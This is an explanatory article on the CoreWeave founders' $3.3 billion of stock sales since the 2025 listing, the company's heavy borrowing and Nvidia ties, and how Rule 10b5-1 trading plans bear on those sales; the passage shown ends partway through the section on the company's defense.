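# CoreWeave's founder stock sales and its debt

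## CoreWeave, its founders and what was reported in October 2026

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips to AI developers and pays for them mostly with borrowed money. In mid-October 2026, Bloomberg reported that its three co-founders had sold $3.3 billion of their stock since the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2025. They sold $2.4 billion of that in 2026, according to *CoreWeave's Founders Have Sold $3.3 Billion of Stock Since Its IPO* (Ehsan, 2026). That week, the shares were down more than 60% from their June 2025 peak, and the company's bonds were falling too. Its total debt was $35.6 billion in the middle of 2026, according to *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI 'neocloud' provider will claw its* (Edwards, 2026). Investors connected these facts because the founders had been selling shares while CoreWeave was still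 raising money to build.

When a CoreWeave founder sells shares on the market, the buyer pays the founder and the company neither gains nor loses money, so the sales didn't change its debts. People were bothered by what the sales signalled. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Founders' $3.3 Billion Stock Sales Have Retail Investors Worried* (2026) cites a thread on the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets in which small investors were already comparing the company and its rivals to WorldCom and Lehman Brothers, two of the largest bankruptcies in American history. The thread dates from the evening of 15 October. The share price had its steepest one-day fall of the week, 15.46%, the day before, so the report on the founders can't have caused it.

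### From mining cryptocurrency to renting out AI chips

Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 to mine ethereum, a cryptocurrency (Sternlicht, 2025, *Two months after CoreWeave's IPO fizzled, the AI company has surged 250%*). Miners ran computers around the clock on the calculations that kept the currency's records, and received newly issued coins in return. They used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw video-game images, which can do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. CoreWeave stockpiled Nvidia's GPUs early on. AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic in bulk, and in 2019 the company switched to renting out its computing power over the internet.

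By June 2026 CoreWeave ran nearly 50 data centers in North America and Europe and charged customers by the hour, according to 杨, in *CoreWeave三位联创IPO以来套现逾23亿美元，机构股东抛售55亿美元*. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. The company's results release for the second quarter of 2026, *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*, reported 1.5 gigawatts of active power and about 3.7 gigawatts of contracted power. More than half of its contracted capacity was therefore not yet running, which explains much of why it keeps borrowing.

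Investors call companies like CoreWeave neoclouds, meaning that their main business is renting out computing power on AI chips. The established cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) rent out all kinds of computing and have large, profitable parent companies to fund them. Neoclouds have to find their funding elsewhere. Edwards reports that the research firm Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs.

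Microsoft, CoreWeave's best-known customer, is also one of its competitors. It supplied over 70% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the top three customers together supplied 72%, so CoreWeave still depended on a few customers, though slightly less on any single one. OpenAI is another major customer, and Meta and the French AI startup Poolside have also signed up.

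Microsoft has its own cloud but rents from neoclouds mainly for speed, according to I/O Fund, an investment research blog. A neocloud can often bring new chips into service faster than a big technology company can through its own building program. Renting also keeps the cost of the equipment off the customer's balance sheet. But Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Sternlicht in June 2025 that Microsoft and Google had turned to CoreWeave only because they couldn't get enough chips from Nvidia. He expected their need for CoreWeave to fade before their contracts of three to five years ran out.

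So far, CoreWeave's signed contracts are evidence against Luria's prediction. Its backlog, the company's own count of future revenue from signed customer contracts, rose from $30 billion to $55.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and reached about $104 billion by mid-2026. But a five-year contract from 2025 still has most of its term left, so the prediction hasn't really been tested yet.

CoreWeave also has a case that it offers more than access to chips. Morningstar's *CRWV*, an analyst's page dated October 2026, rates its service as the best among AI clouds, attributes this to how closely it builds around Nvidia's technology, and expects it to keep running the chips more efficiently than the big three. The headline of the same analyst's latest report says that CoreWeave's use of leverage raises investor concerns. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, objects to the description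 of the company as a reseller of GPUs. Goldman (2025), in *CoreWeave CEO*, reports his argument that CoreWeave writes its own software for coordinating thousands of chips, and that it has bought software firms such as Weights & Biases to offer developers more than raw computing.

CoreWeave is still losing money. In the second quarter it lost $626 million on revenue of $2.58 billion, which was up 112% from a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). Net interest was $640 million, about a quarter of revenue, and without it the company would have roughly broken even. CoreWeave held $46.7 billion of property and equipment, most of it GPUs, which some investors fear will lose value quickly as Nvidia releases better ones.

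### The founders and the listing

The three sellers are Intrator; Brian Venturo, the chief strategy officer; and Brannin McBee, the chief development officer. All three came from finance rather than technology, as Fortune (2025) noted in a piece on their sudden wealth. McBee is heavily involved in the borrowing. In an interview the *Financial Times* published the same week the sales made news, he said he wanted to borrow from insurance companies, whose access to capital "is unlimited". Intrator had told analysts in August that "our conviction in our strategy has never been stronger". These remarks read badly next to $3.3 billion of sales, though the founders still held about 20% of the company between them, and a spokesperson called the sales "pre-scheduled, fully disclosed, and entirely standard".

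Peter Salanki, the chief technology officer, posed with the founders for press photographs on the day of the listing. The three sellers' $3.3 billion total does not include any trades by Salanki.

CoreWeave held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, on 28 March 2025. Investors were doubtful, and the company lowered its price and cut the size of the offering, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *CoreWeave三位联合创始人自IPO以来合计套现33亿美元，公司发言人称其仍合计持股约20%* (2026). It raised $1.5 billion by selling 37.5 million shares at $40 each. Nvidia supported the sale with an order of about $250 million, a sixth of the total. The stock closed its first day one cent above the offer price.

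Intrator later called the listing "incredibly successful" given its timing, days before President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs shook the markets. After a slow start, the share price rose 359%, to roughly $184, by June 2025. On 16 October 2026 it closed at $61.39, still more than 50% above the listing price but two thirds below the peak.

### Nvidia's part in the business

Nvidia makes and sells the chips that CoreWeave rents out, and is also a large shareholder. After its order at the listing, it invested another $2 billion in January 2026, at $87.20 a share. At the closing price on 16 October, the shares it bought in January were worth about $1.4 billion. It held about 10% of the company that month. Nvidia is also a customer and has agreed to pay for cloud services that run on its chips, through an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion.

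Critics call this circular financing, in which one company invests in another that then buys the investor's products. They worry that Nvidia is funding some of the demand that appears in its own sales, because it gives CoreWeave cash and books CoreWeave's chip purchases as sales. They also worry that the blue-chip customer in CoreWeave's order book is Nvidia, a supplier with a strong interest in keeping CoreWeave buying.

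CoreWeave has responded publicly in general terms. At a *Fortune* conference in December 2025, Intrator took a single question about the accusations of circular financing, the insider stock sales and the reliance on Nvidia. Intrator replied that CoreWeave was challenging three enormous companies in one of the most stable businesses, which required a new business model for building and running a cloud, and defended the debt as a new way of financing AI infrastructure. These claims may all be true, but they don't address the accusation.

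A better defense is that Nvidia's sums are too small to support the crude version of the criticism, in which Nvidia is simply buying its own chips. Its order at the listing and its January investment come to $2.25 billion, while CoreWeave has $46.7 billion of property and equipment. Even allowing for money it put in before the listing, Nvidia seems very unlikely to have funded more than a small part of CoreWeave's chip purchases. Lenders have funded most of them. Nvidia's $6.3 billion order equals about 6% of CoreWeave's backlog.

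Nvidia's backing may be part of the reason lenders are comfortable with CoreWeave, and the total Nvidia has invested doesn't measure that effect. If Nvidia lost interest, CoreWeave would lose a favored supplier, a major shareholder and a customer at the same time.

### Shareholders, lenders and bond yields

CoreWeave's founders own shares, while the people who financed its chips mostly own debt, which carries very different risks when a company gets into trouble.

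A lender is owed fixed sums on fixed dates, with interest along the way and the original amount at the end. A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. A shareholder owns part of the company and has a claim on whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. If the company fails, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as a set of chips, are paid first from the proceeds of those assets. Bondholders who have only the company's general promise to pay rank behind those lenders for those proceeds. Shareholders are paid last and often get nothing, but there is no limit on what they can make if the company does well, whereas a lender never gets more than the loan and the agreed interest.

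When a company has a lot of debt, a small change in the value of its assets causes a much larger percentage change in the value of the shareholders' stake. *中金：AI"次贷"的金融裂缝*, by 林 and 车 for the Chinese investment bank CICC, reports that liabilities in a sample of neoclouds averaged about 84% of assets in 2025, compared with about 45% at large technology companies. If a company has $100 of assets and $84 of liabilities, the shareholders' stake is $16. An 8% fall in the value of the assets would halve that stake to $8, while the lenders would still be fully covered. A 20% fall would leave the shareholders with nothing and the lenders $4 short. Luria argued in 2025 that CoreWeave's debts were so large that shareholders owned very little of the company.

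It follows that a plunge in the shares of such a company needn't mean that its lenders are in danger. A fall in its bonds is a more worrying sign, because bondholders lose money on a default only once the shareholders' cushion has gone, or nearly so. (Bonds can also fall because interest rates in general have risen, but that affects all borrowers.)

Newspapers usually report a fall in bond prices as a rise in yield. The yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn by paying today's price and holding the bond until it is repaid. The bond's payments are fixed, so a lower price means a higher return. Suppose a bond pays $10 a year for five years and then repays $100. At a price of $100, it yields 10%. If buyers want 15% for the risk, they will pay only about $83 and gain the other $17 when the bond is repaid. This example is close to CICC's figures for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which show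 yields of around 10% in the first half of 2026 and around 15% in October.

CoreWeave still owes the same $10 a year on each $100 of those existing bonds. The holders who bought at full price bear the loss. The higher yield affects the company when it next borrows, because new lenders can compare their terms with what the old bonds offer. A buyer earns the 15% only if CoreWeave makes every payment on time, and much of the gap between 10% and 15% compensates for the chance that it won't.

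## What the founders sold and what they kept

Venturo has sold the most stock of the three founders. By mid-October 2026, he had sold more than $1.2 billion since the listing, McBee $1.06 billion and Intrator roughly $970 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Ehsan. Intrator sold less than $70 million in 2025 and more than $907 million in 2026. The three founders' sales add up to about $3.2 billion. Bloomberg's total was $3.3 billion, but rounding can explain the gap, since Venturo's "more than $1.2 billion" could mean $1.25 billion.

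Venturo had sold $1.1 billion of stock by June 2026, according to an earlier Bloomberg count cited by Oninvest. About $833 million of that came from sales in 2026, which leaves a little under $300 million for 2025. McBee's figures can be worked out by subtraction.

| | 2025 (from mid-August) | 2026 (to mid-October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venturo | about $0.3 billion (estimate) | about $0.95 billion (estimate) | over $1.2 billion |
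| McBee | about $0.5 billion (estimate) | about $0.55 billion (estimate) | $1.06 billion |
| Intrator | under $0.07 billion | over $0.907 billion | about $0.97 billion |
| All three | about $0.9 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.3 billion |

### How the total grew

The founders couldn't sell shares for the first four and a half months after the listing because a lockup barred insiders from selling until mid-August 2025. They therefore missed the June 2025 peak. Venturo sold on 20 August, days after the lockup ended, for about $91 a share, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Brian M. Venturo* (2025).

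Press counts of the sales then rose quickly, but they don't all cover the same people. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Insiders Sold $1 Billion Post-IPO as AI Rich Cash Out* (2025), published that October, put sales by all insiders at $1 billion. The largest seller was Jack Cogen, a director, with $477 million in the third quarter, followed by McBee with $426 million. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) added about $600 million from later filings and reached $1.6 billion by late January 2026, again for all insiders. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Founders Have Sold $2.3 Billion in Stock Since IPO* (2026) put sales by "the company's executives" at $2.3 billion by June, most of it from the three founders. The $3.3 billion figure in October covers only the founders.

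Plotting those four numbers as one line would misrepresent the history. The founders' own sales totaled about $0.9 billion by the end of 2025, and Cogen's sales account for much of the difference between that and TheEnergyMag's $1.6 billion.

Ehsan writes that the founders' selling has sped up, and $2.4 billion in 2026 against $0.9 billion in 2025 certainly looks that way. But 2025 had only four and a half months in which they could sell, and the 2026 figure covers nine and a half. Per month, the three sold about $200 million in 2025 and about $250 million in 2026, which is a much smaller change. All of it comes from Intrator, who went from around $15 million a month to around $95 million. Venturo and McBee together went from about $185 million a month to a bit under $160 million. (The inputs are rounded, and share prices differed between the two periods, so it's safest to read that as "no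 faster" rather than as a slowdown.)

Venturo's sales were very uneven during 2026. He sold $734 million in the second quarter, making him the second-largest insider seller at any American company in that period. Much of that seems to have come from sales within a two-week span. At the end of March his investment company, West Clay Capital, held 10.6 million shares, according to PortfolioSavvy (2026). By 15 April it held 7.8 million, and three family trusts had also cut their holdings. Together, West Clay and the trusts held 3.7 million fewer shares. If all of those shares were sold on the market at between $80 and $109 each, they brought in $300 million to $400 million, around half of his total for the quarter.

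### What the founders got per share

American company insiders report each trade to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, on a Form 4, normally within two business days. These filings show that the founders' proceeds depended heavily on the day they sold. On 29 October 2025 Venturo converted 281,250 shares for sale and received $38.8 million, with the first lot selling at about $135, according to PortfolioSavvy. On 4 March 2026 he converted the same number and received $22.3 million, 42% less, according to PortfolioSavvy. By 27 April the price had recovered, and he sold roughly 340,000 shares at about $106 to $112, according to Filings Track's *Form 4* (2026).

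Intrator's early trades were small. He sold $9.39 million of stock on 5 November 2025, at about $113 to $118 a share, as Investing.com reported in *Coreweave CEO Intrator sells $9.39 million in shares* (2025). In 2026 his sales became much larger and very regular. Paydirt's *Michael N Intrator sold $26.5M of CoreWeave (CRWV)* lists sales of between 305,000 and 308,000 shares on each of eight consecutive Tuesdays, from 11 August to 29 September. Together they brought in $218 million, an average of about $89 a share.

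He usually sold 307,692 shares at a time, which is 4 million divided by 13, the number of weeks in a quarter. Presumably his trading plan specified a round number of shares and spread it evenly over the quarter. He sold that number on 5 May at about $128 a share and again on 28 July, when the direct sales that Filings Track describes were at $65 to $69. He also sold $27.2 million of stock on 11 August, the day he made his remark to analysts about conviction.

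The three founders sold an estimated 32 million shares, probably at an average price of a little over $100. At the 15 October close of $69.69, those shares were worth nearly a third less than the founders had received for them, according to 金融界. The founders did better than anyone who held until October, but much worse than they would have if they had been free to sell in June 2025.

### What the $3.3 billion includes

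The total is gross proceeds before tax, and some of the money went to other members of the founders' families.

McBee's filing with the SEC (2026) for 6 July lists his sale of 144,000 shares that he owned directly. His wife sold 25,000, a trust for his wife and their child sold another 25,000, and a family company sold 3,000. Together they sold 197,000 shares for about $17 million, at prices from about $83 to $87. A second part of the filing covers further sales by a grantor retained annuity trust, an estate-planning device that pays its creator a fixed sum each year and passes any further growth to heirs with little or no gift tax. News reports attribute all of these sales to McBee.

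Leaving out the trusts and family companies would make the totals much smaller. For example, all of Venturo's sales on 27 April went through West Clay Capital and a family trust.

Most of the shares in these filings started out as Class B stock, which the founders convert one for one into the Class A shares that trade on Nasdaq. The filings list the conversion as a separate transaction on the same day, which can look like the exercise of stock options, which let an executive buy shares at a price fixed long ago. Shares from exercised options count toward the total once a founder sells them, but in April 2026 the three founders still had about 7.5 million options that they could have exercised and hadn't. The cost of exercising would hardly matter, because outstanding options across the company had an average exercise price of $1.76 at the end of 2025.

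The total also leaves out $488 million of stock that the founders sold privately in 2023 and 2024, before the listing. Including those sales, they have sold about $3.8 billion of CoreWeave stock.

### What they still own

In June 2026, Bloomberg put the founders' combined stake at about 18% of the company, according to Oninvest. In October, a company spokesperson put it at about 20% and said the founders were three of the six largest shareholders. They had sold around $1 billion of stock in between. Paydirt counts 45 filings by Intrator over twelve months and no purchases, so purchases by the founders can't explain the higher figure.

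The two figures probably come from different dates and ways of counting. CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, lists every founder's holdings on 15 April 2026, including shares held by spouses, trusts and family companies. There were 543 million shares in all.

| | Shares held, April 2026 | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
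|---|---|---|---|
| Intrator | 59.1 million | 10.9% | 37.7% |
| Venturo | 26.3 million | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| McBee | 20.6 million | 3.8% | 14.1% |
| All three | 106.0 million | 19.5% | 69.7% |

Including the founders' exercisable options and soon-to-vest stock awards raises their April stake from 19.5% to 20.6%. Either number is "about 20%". Bloomberg's 18% fits the count without options, after another eight weeks of heavy selling. The October statement fits the April figures but is hard to reconcile with the sales that followed.

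Bloomberg's 18% was about 98 million shares, and the founders then sold about $1 billion of stock. At roughly $89 a share, Intrator's average price in August and September, that is 11 or 12 million shares. By mid-October they would have had around 87 million left out of about 551 million, or roughly 16% of the company (17% with options). The company's 20% still looks too high, though this estimate could be off by a percentage point or so and the company may be counting unvested awards that the proxy leaves out.

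Individual filings can also make a founder's stake look smaller than it is. Filings Track's summary of Intrator's trades on 28 July reports that the holdings of his family company, Omnadora Capital, had fallen to zero, but that figure covers only Class A shares. Omnadora held 24.6 million Class B shares in April, more than McBee's whole stake.

The three founders have also sold very different fractions of their shares. McBee has sold 40.4% of the shares he held at the listing, not counting options. Intrator's direct holding of Class A shares fell by almost exactly 3 million between 15 April and 28 July, which matches fifteen weekly sales of 200,000, with the rest of each week's shares coming from Omnadora. If he sold the full 307,692 shares a week from mid-April to the end of September, he sold 7.4 million in total, about an eighth of his April stake. The group as a whole has sold 32 million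 shares, a bit over a quarter of its total, and kept 87 million.

Those 87 million shares were worth about $6 billion at the 15 October close and about $4 billion three weeks later, when the stock was at $46.40. The founders had taken out a lot of money since the listing, but they still had more in the company.

### Ownership and votes

The votes in the table are far out of proportion to the shares because Class B stock carries ten votes a share and Class A carries one. The founders own all the Class B stock. In April they owned less than a fifth of the company but held more than two thirds of the votes.

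A founder's Class B share carries ten votes, but the buyer receives an ordinary Class A share with one. Selling therefore reduces the founders' control, but slowly. Together they keep a majority of the votes until their Class B shares fall to one eleventh of all shares, or about 50 million of 551 million, when their votes would equal those of all the other shares. They had about 87 million shares left in October, nearly all Class B, so they could sell more than they have sold since the listing and still outvote everyone else combined.

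The three founders don't have to vote the same way. Intrator, Venturo, entities connected to McBee and other early investors had agreed to vote together on matters such as choosing directors, but that agreement ended when the company went public. No founder alone has a majority of the votes, though Intrator comes closest.

Outside shareholders can do little to oppose the founders' sales or the company's borrowing other than sell their own shares. They can't replace the board if the founders vote together against them.

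### Other sellers

The biggest seller is Magnetar, an Illinois investment firm that lent to CoreWeave early on. It had sold more than $5.5 billion of CoreWeave stock by June 2026, as 杨 reported that month, compared with the founders' $3.3 billion. Magnetar got many of its shares very cheaply, converting $55 million of loan notes into 24.5 million shares in September 2024, at about $2.24 each. In April 2026 it still had an interest in 77.7 million shares, including about 12 million it had the right to buy under warrants. This was a larger economic stake than Intrator's, but it carried only 5.3% of the votes.

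Magnetar's selling is probably weaker evidence about CoreWeave's prospects than the founders' selling. An investment fund eventually has to return money to its investors, and a position that has grown many times over is an obvious choice to cut. Magnetar also made a small purchase in March 2026, using an old right to buy $15 million of stock at the listing price of $40.

Cogen outsold McBee in the third quarter of 2025. He still held 15.3 million shares in April 2026, when he told the board that he wouldn't stand for re-election. According to CoreWeave's proxy statement, his decision didn't result from any disagreement with the company. He was due to leave the board at the June meeting, and former directors mostly stop filing Form 4s, so any sales since then will be much harder to track.

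Nitin Agrawal, the chief financial officer, holds far less stock. He and his family had about 364,000 shares in April, worth roughly $40 million at the $109 a share that the trading firm Jane Street paid CoreWeave for new stock that month. Intrator sold almost as much on 5 May.

At least one insider sold shares after the October slump, but the sale was small. Chen Goldberg, an executive vice president, sold 19,904 shares on 5 November for $925,536, an average of $46.50 each, to cover tax on stock awards, according to Wallace (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) EVP Chen Goldberg Sells 19,904 Shares of Company Stock*. Paydirt's list of Intrator's trades ends on 29 September, so it doesn't show whether he kept selling as the price fell. If he kept selling the same number of shares each Tuesday, they would have brought in about $14 million a week at early November prices, around half the September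 amount.

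## What sales under pre-arranged trading plans reveal

杨 reported that all of the founders' sales up to June 2026 went through Rule 10b5-1 plans. Under such a plan, an insider sets written terms in advance, and a broker sells the shares without further decisions by the insider. If the plan works as intended, the date of a sale is not evidence of what the seller knew that day, though the sale may be evidence of what the seller thought when signing the plan.

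### How a plan works

American law bars insiders from trading on material nonpublic information, meaning facts that the public doesn't have and that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chief executives nearly always know such facts, so a strict reading would stop them from selling for much of the year. The SEC created Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to address this problem. *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, explains that an executive who adopts a trading plan while holding no inside information can keep selling under it after learning some. The plan is an affirmative defense, so an executive accused of insider trading has to show that it met the rule's conditions.

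CoreWeave's *Insider Trading Policy* (2026) requires an executive to certify in writing, at most two business days before adopting a pre-arranged trading plan, that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith. They can adopt the plan only during a trading window, which opens after the market has had two full trading days to absorb the quarterly results and closes on the 14th day of the quarter's last month. The plan sets the number of shares and the dates, and the founders' plans also set minimum prices. After a waiting period, the broker (Morgan Stanley runs CoreWeave's plans) sells shares whenever the plan's conditions are met, and the executive reports each sale on a Form 4. An executive who wants to cancel a plan needs approval from the company's compliance officer.

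Intrator's sale of 5 November 2025, at about $113 to $118 a share, shows how much this protection can matter. Five days later CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because a developer was late with a data center, and by about 12 November the shares were trading around $86, according to PortfolioSavvy (2025). He had very probably arranged the sale in the spring, since PortfolioSavvy's *Michael N. Intrator* (2026) shows him still selling in January under a plan he adopted on 23 May 2025. If so, whether he knew about the delay by 5 November makes no legal difference, provided that he had no inside information in May and didn't interfere with the plan afterwards.

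### The SEC's 2022 amendments

For the rule's first two decades, the SEC set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and selling under it. An executive could sign a plan, sell a few days later and still claim the defense. The SEC voted unanimously to tighten the rule on 14 December 2022, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The SEC said it was concerned about "abuse of the rule to trade securities opportunistically", as quoted by Manatt.

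The biggest change was the waiting period. Officers and directors must now wait until the later of two dates, as Miller Nash's *SEC Rule Amendments on Insider Trading Arrangements* sets out:

- 90 days after they adopt the plan
- two business days after the company files its quarterly or annual report for the quarter in which they adopted it

Officers and directors never have to wait more than 120 days between signing a plan and the first sale. Other employees wait 30 days, and companies trading in their own shares don't have to wait. The SEC first proposed a flat 120 days for officers and directors but settled on a shorter period after receiving more than 160 comment letters, according to the law firm Katten. The wait allows time for most of what an executive knew when signing the plan to become public or outdated before the first sale.

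The amendments also bar executives from having overlapping plans, because they could otherwise set up several and cancel whichever ones later news made unattractive. They can sign a new plan while an old one is running only if sales under the new one start after the old one finishes. They can use only one single-trade plan in any twelve months, since that kind is the easiest to time around a piece of news. If they change the amount, price or timing of sales, the SEC treats the change as a new plan with a new waiting period, according to BakerHostetler, another law firm. Officers and directors must also certify that they have no inside information, and everyone who uses a plan must act in good faith for as long as it runs.

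Companies must now report each quarter which officers and directors adopted or ended a plan, when, and for how many shares, but they don't have to disclose the price limits. According to Proskauer, Form 4 filings from 1 April 2023 onward also show whether an insider sold shares under a plan and when they adopted it. Most of what follows about CoreWeave's founders comes from these disclosures.

### What research has found about insider sales

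Research on older plans supports the SEC's suspicions. In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Alan Jagolinzer studied about 117,000 plan trades by 3,426 executives at 1,241 companies. In early results from the study, plan trades beat the market by about 6% over six months, while trades that colleagues made outside plans beat it by 1.9%. (A sale beats the market if the shares then do worse than the market.) He also found that executives tended to cancel sales plans shortly before good news.

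*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch, Quinn and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 20,000 plans adopted between 2016 and 2020 and identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first sale, a plan covering only one sale, and a first sale before the results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Share prices tended to fall after sales under such plans. About 39% of all the plans started selling within 60 days, and about half covered a single trade.

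Most research on insider sales, with or without plans, finds much less evidence that they predict returns. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) found that insiders' purchases at American companies from 1975 to 1995 predicted returns but their sales did not. *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003) found that purchases earned an estimated 6% a year or more above what their risk would justify, and found no significant effect for sales. The usual explanation is that insiders sell for many reasons, such as paying taxes, buying a house or settling a divorce, but buy mostly because they expect the price to rise.

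These findings are compatible if most insider sales carry no information and a minority carry a lot. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) found a similar pattern in *Decoding Inside Information*. They set aside insiders who traded in the same calendar month year after year. A portfolio following the remaining insiders earned an abnormal return of 0.82% a month, while one following the routine traders earned almost no abnormal return. CoreWeave hasn't been public long enough for anyone to apply that test to its founders, so their plans have to be judged on other features.

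### The founders' plans

Venturo adopted a plan on 21 May 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy, and Intrator adopted his two days later. Both adopted them during the lockup, which CoreWeave (2025) expected to end at the close of trading on 14 August. Venturo was selling by 20 August, 91 days after he adopted his plan and about as early as the rule allowed. McBee adopted a plan on 2 September 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy (2025), but he couldn't use it before December, so his $426 million of pre-arranged sales in the third quarter must have come from an earlier plan.

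CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) and its quarterly report for early 2026 list the sizes of the later plans. The table combines each founder's shares with those held by relatives, trusts and family companies.

| Founder | Adopted | Maximum shares | Planned selling period | Days from adoption to planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venturo | 13 Nov 2025 | 7.4 million | 1 Apr to 31 Dec 2026 | 139 |
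| McBee | 17 Nov 2025 | 4.0 million | 23 Feb to 29 Apr 2026 | 98 |
| Intrator | 20 Nov 2025 | 9.1 million | 1 Apr to 30 Sep 2026 | 132 |
| McBee | 5 Mar 2026 | 6.0 million | 8 Jun to 26 Aug 2026 | 95 |

The four plans together covered up to 26.4 million shares and probably accounted for most of the founders' $2.4 billion of sales in 2026.

These plans look fine by the three warning signs. All had waits of more than 90 days, and none was for a single sale. McBee's November plan is slightly odd because its planned start came three days before CoreWeave announced its results for that quarter and a week before it filed its annual report on 2 March. Under the rule, he couldn't have started selling until about 4 March. The annual report calls the start date an estimate, and another executive's plan has the same start date, so the broker presumably started later.

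But passing these tests is only weak evidence in a plan's favor, because the amendments turned the first and third warning signs into breaches of the rule's conditions. Nearly any plan that qualifies for the defense today would avoid both.

The three November plans came after CoreWeave had announced bad news. On 10 November, it lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also cut its forecast for capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, though it expected spending to rise sharply in 2026. The customer affected by the data-center delay had agreed to a later schedule, so the contract kept its full value. The shares had fallen by about a quarter in a week. An executive hoping to profit from hidden bad news would have wanted to adopt a plan before the announcement.

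CoreWeave's three founders and two other executives, Agrawal and Goldberg, adopted or changed trading plans between 13 and 20 November. The company's trading window explains this timing better than coordination does, because it effectively opened on 13 November, the day Venturo signed, and was due to close in mid-December. The window doesn't explain why, just after a steep fall in the share price, the founders wanted the option to sell 20.4 million shares, nearly 4% of the company.

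When McBee signed his March plan, the shares were at about $79, lower than in mid-November. CoreWeave had just reported $5.1 billion of revenue for 2025, a net loss of $1.2 billion and, according to CoreWeave (2026), a backlog of $66.8 billion. Its annual report also disclosed continuing weaknesses in its financial controls, which it said had caused no material misstatement. The new plan allowed McBee and his family to sell six million shares in less than twelve weeks, 50% more than the November plan allowed. Those shares were equal to 29% of his April stake.

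### How closely the sales followed the plans

The plans explain several patterns in the founders' filings. Intrator's plan allowed his broker to sell 5,525,000 shares he held directly and 2,975,000 held by Omnadora, a 65:35 split. His usual weekly sale of 307,692 shares divides in the same ratio into 200,000 and 107,692, which matches the steady fall in his direct holding. The last sale on Paydirt's list, on 29 September, was on the final Tuesday before the plan was due to end. The trading window had closed two weeks earlier, so if Intrator sold in October as the price fell, he must have had another plan.

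McBee's March plan also suggests that a press report understated his family's sales. The Motley Fool's *Should You Worry That Another CoreWeave Insider Sold?* (2026) describes a sale of 53,000 shares on 10 August for $4.8 million as "a rounding error of his stake". But the plan divides its 6 million shares among McBee, his wife and their trusts, which is consistent with 24 sales of 250,000 shares each. The first part of his filing for 6 July listed 197,000 shares, leaving 53,000 of the 250,000 for the second part. The article therefore probably covered only the second part of the August filing. If so, the family's sales that day came to about $22 million. The article also says the shares came from stock options, but according to the plan, nearly all of them were converted Class B shares.

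Price limits may have kept McBee from selling the maximum his plans allowed. His two plans let him sell up to 10 million shares in 2026. Even at $65, about the lowest price in late July, those shares would have brought in $650 million, but his sales for the year came to only around $550 million.

Price conditions can speed up sales too. Venturo's plan could have run for nine months, but he sold $734 million of stock in the second quarter, which works out to roughly 7 million shares, nearly all the plan covered. Its terms most likely allowed the broker to sell quickly once the price rose in April.

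By Jagolinzer's measure, those spring sales were very well timed. By 16 October, the shares Venturo sold on 27 April were worth around 44% less than he got for them. But he had set the terms of the sales in November, when the share price was about $86. He would have needed to foresee both the spring rise and the autumn fall to time the sales using inside information. That's hard to believe, although a minimum price could have helped him sell after the rise without foreseeing it.

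### What the founders still decided

Under a pre-arranged trading plan, the founders could not decide day to day when to sell, but they chose whether to have a plan, how many shares to put in it and what price to accept. They could also ask to cancel it.

The option to cancel a trading plan lets executives benefit from inside information. Insider trading law punishes trades, and canceling a plan is not a trade. An executive who has a plan to sell in April and learns in March that excellent news is coming can cancel and keep the shares. If the news is going to be terrible, they can let the broker sell. Repeated cancellations would undermine a claim of good faith, and the company has to disclose each one, but executives still have this advantage under the 2022 amendments.

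On 3 March 2026, Cogen, the director who outsold McBee in 2025, ended a plan to sell up to 2 million shares and adopted one for up to 6 million. He couldn't sell under the new plan until June, so he had no plan to use when the shares reached about $128 in early May. That doesn't look like a clever use of inside information. CoreWeave's reports list no founder who cancelled a plan between October 2025 and March 2026.

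Intrator's sales show more about the lowest price he would accept than about his timing. His plan was still selling at under $70 in late July, so in November he must have been willing to accept such a price. Someone trying to exploit a temporary peak would have set a higher limit. He seems to have wanted to turn a fixed part of his fortune into cash almost regardless of price, which is consistent with diversification but hard to reconcile with a belief that the shares were a great bargain.

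The timing of individual sales is therefore weak evidence. Ehsan contrasts the founders' selling with their statements of conviction, and Intrator did sell on the day of his August remark to analysts, but he had almost certainly arranged that sale nine months earlier. He also kept selling on Tuesdays in September while CoreWeave was raising $4.2 billion from convertible notes, a deal it completed on 17 September, according to Equibles' *CRWV · CoreWeave, Inc. · Documents* (2026). He presumably knew about the deal before the public did, but the rule permits pre-arranged sales despite such knowledge.

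The founders' repeated adoption of new plans is better evidence. Venturo and Intrator had each adopted at least two by March 2026, and McBee had adopted at least three with known dates. Each time, a founder chose to keep selling in light of the share price and what they knew about the business. They may have been optimistic and still wanted the cash, but their sales didn't all follow from a single decision made before the listing.

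### The company's defense and its critics

The first part of the company's description of the sales, "pre-scheduled", is accurate for the plans with known dates, because the founders set the terms of those plans at least three months in advance. Those sales were therefore not reactions to each week's news, but this doesn't explain why the founders planned to sell so much stock.

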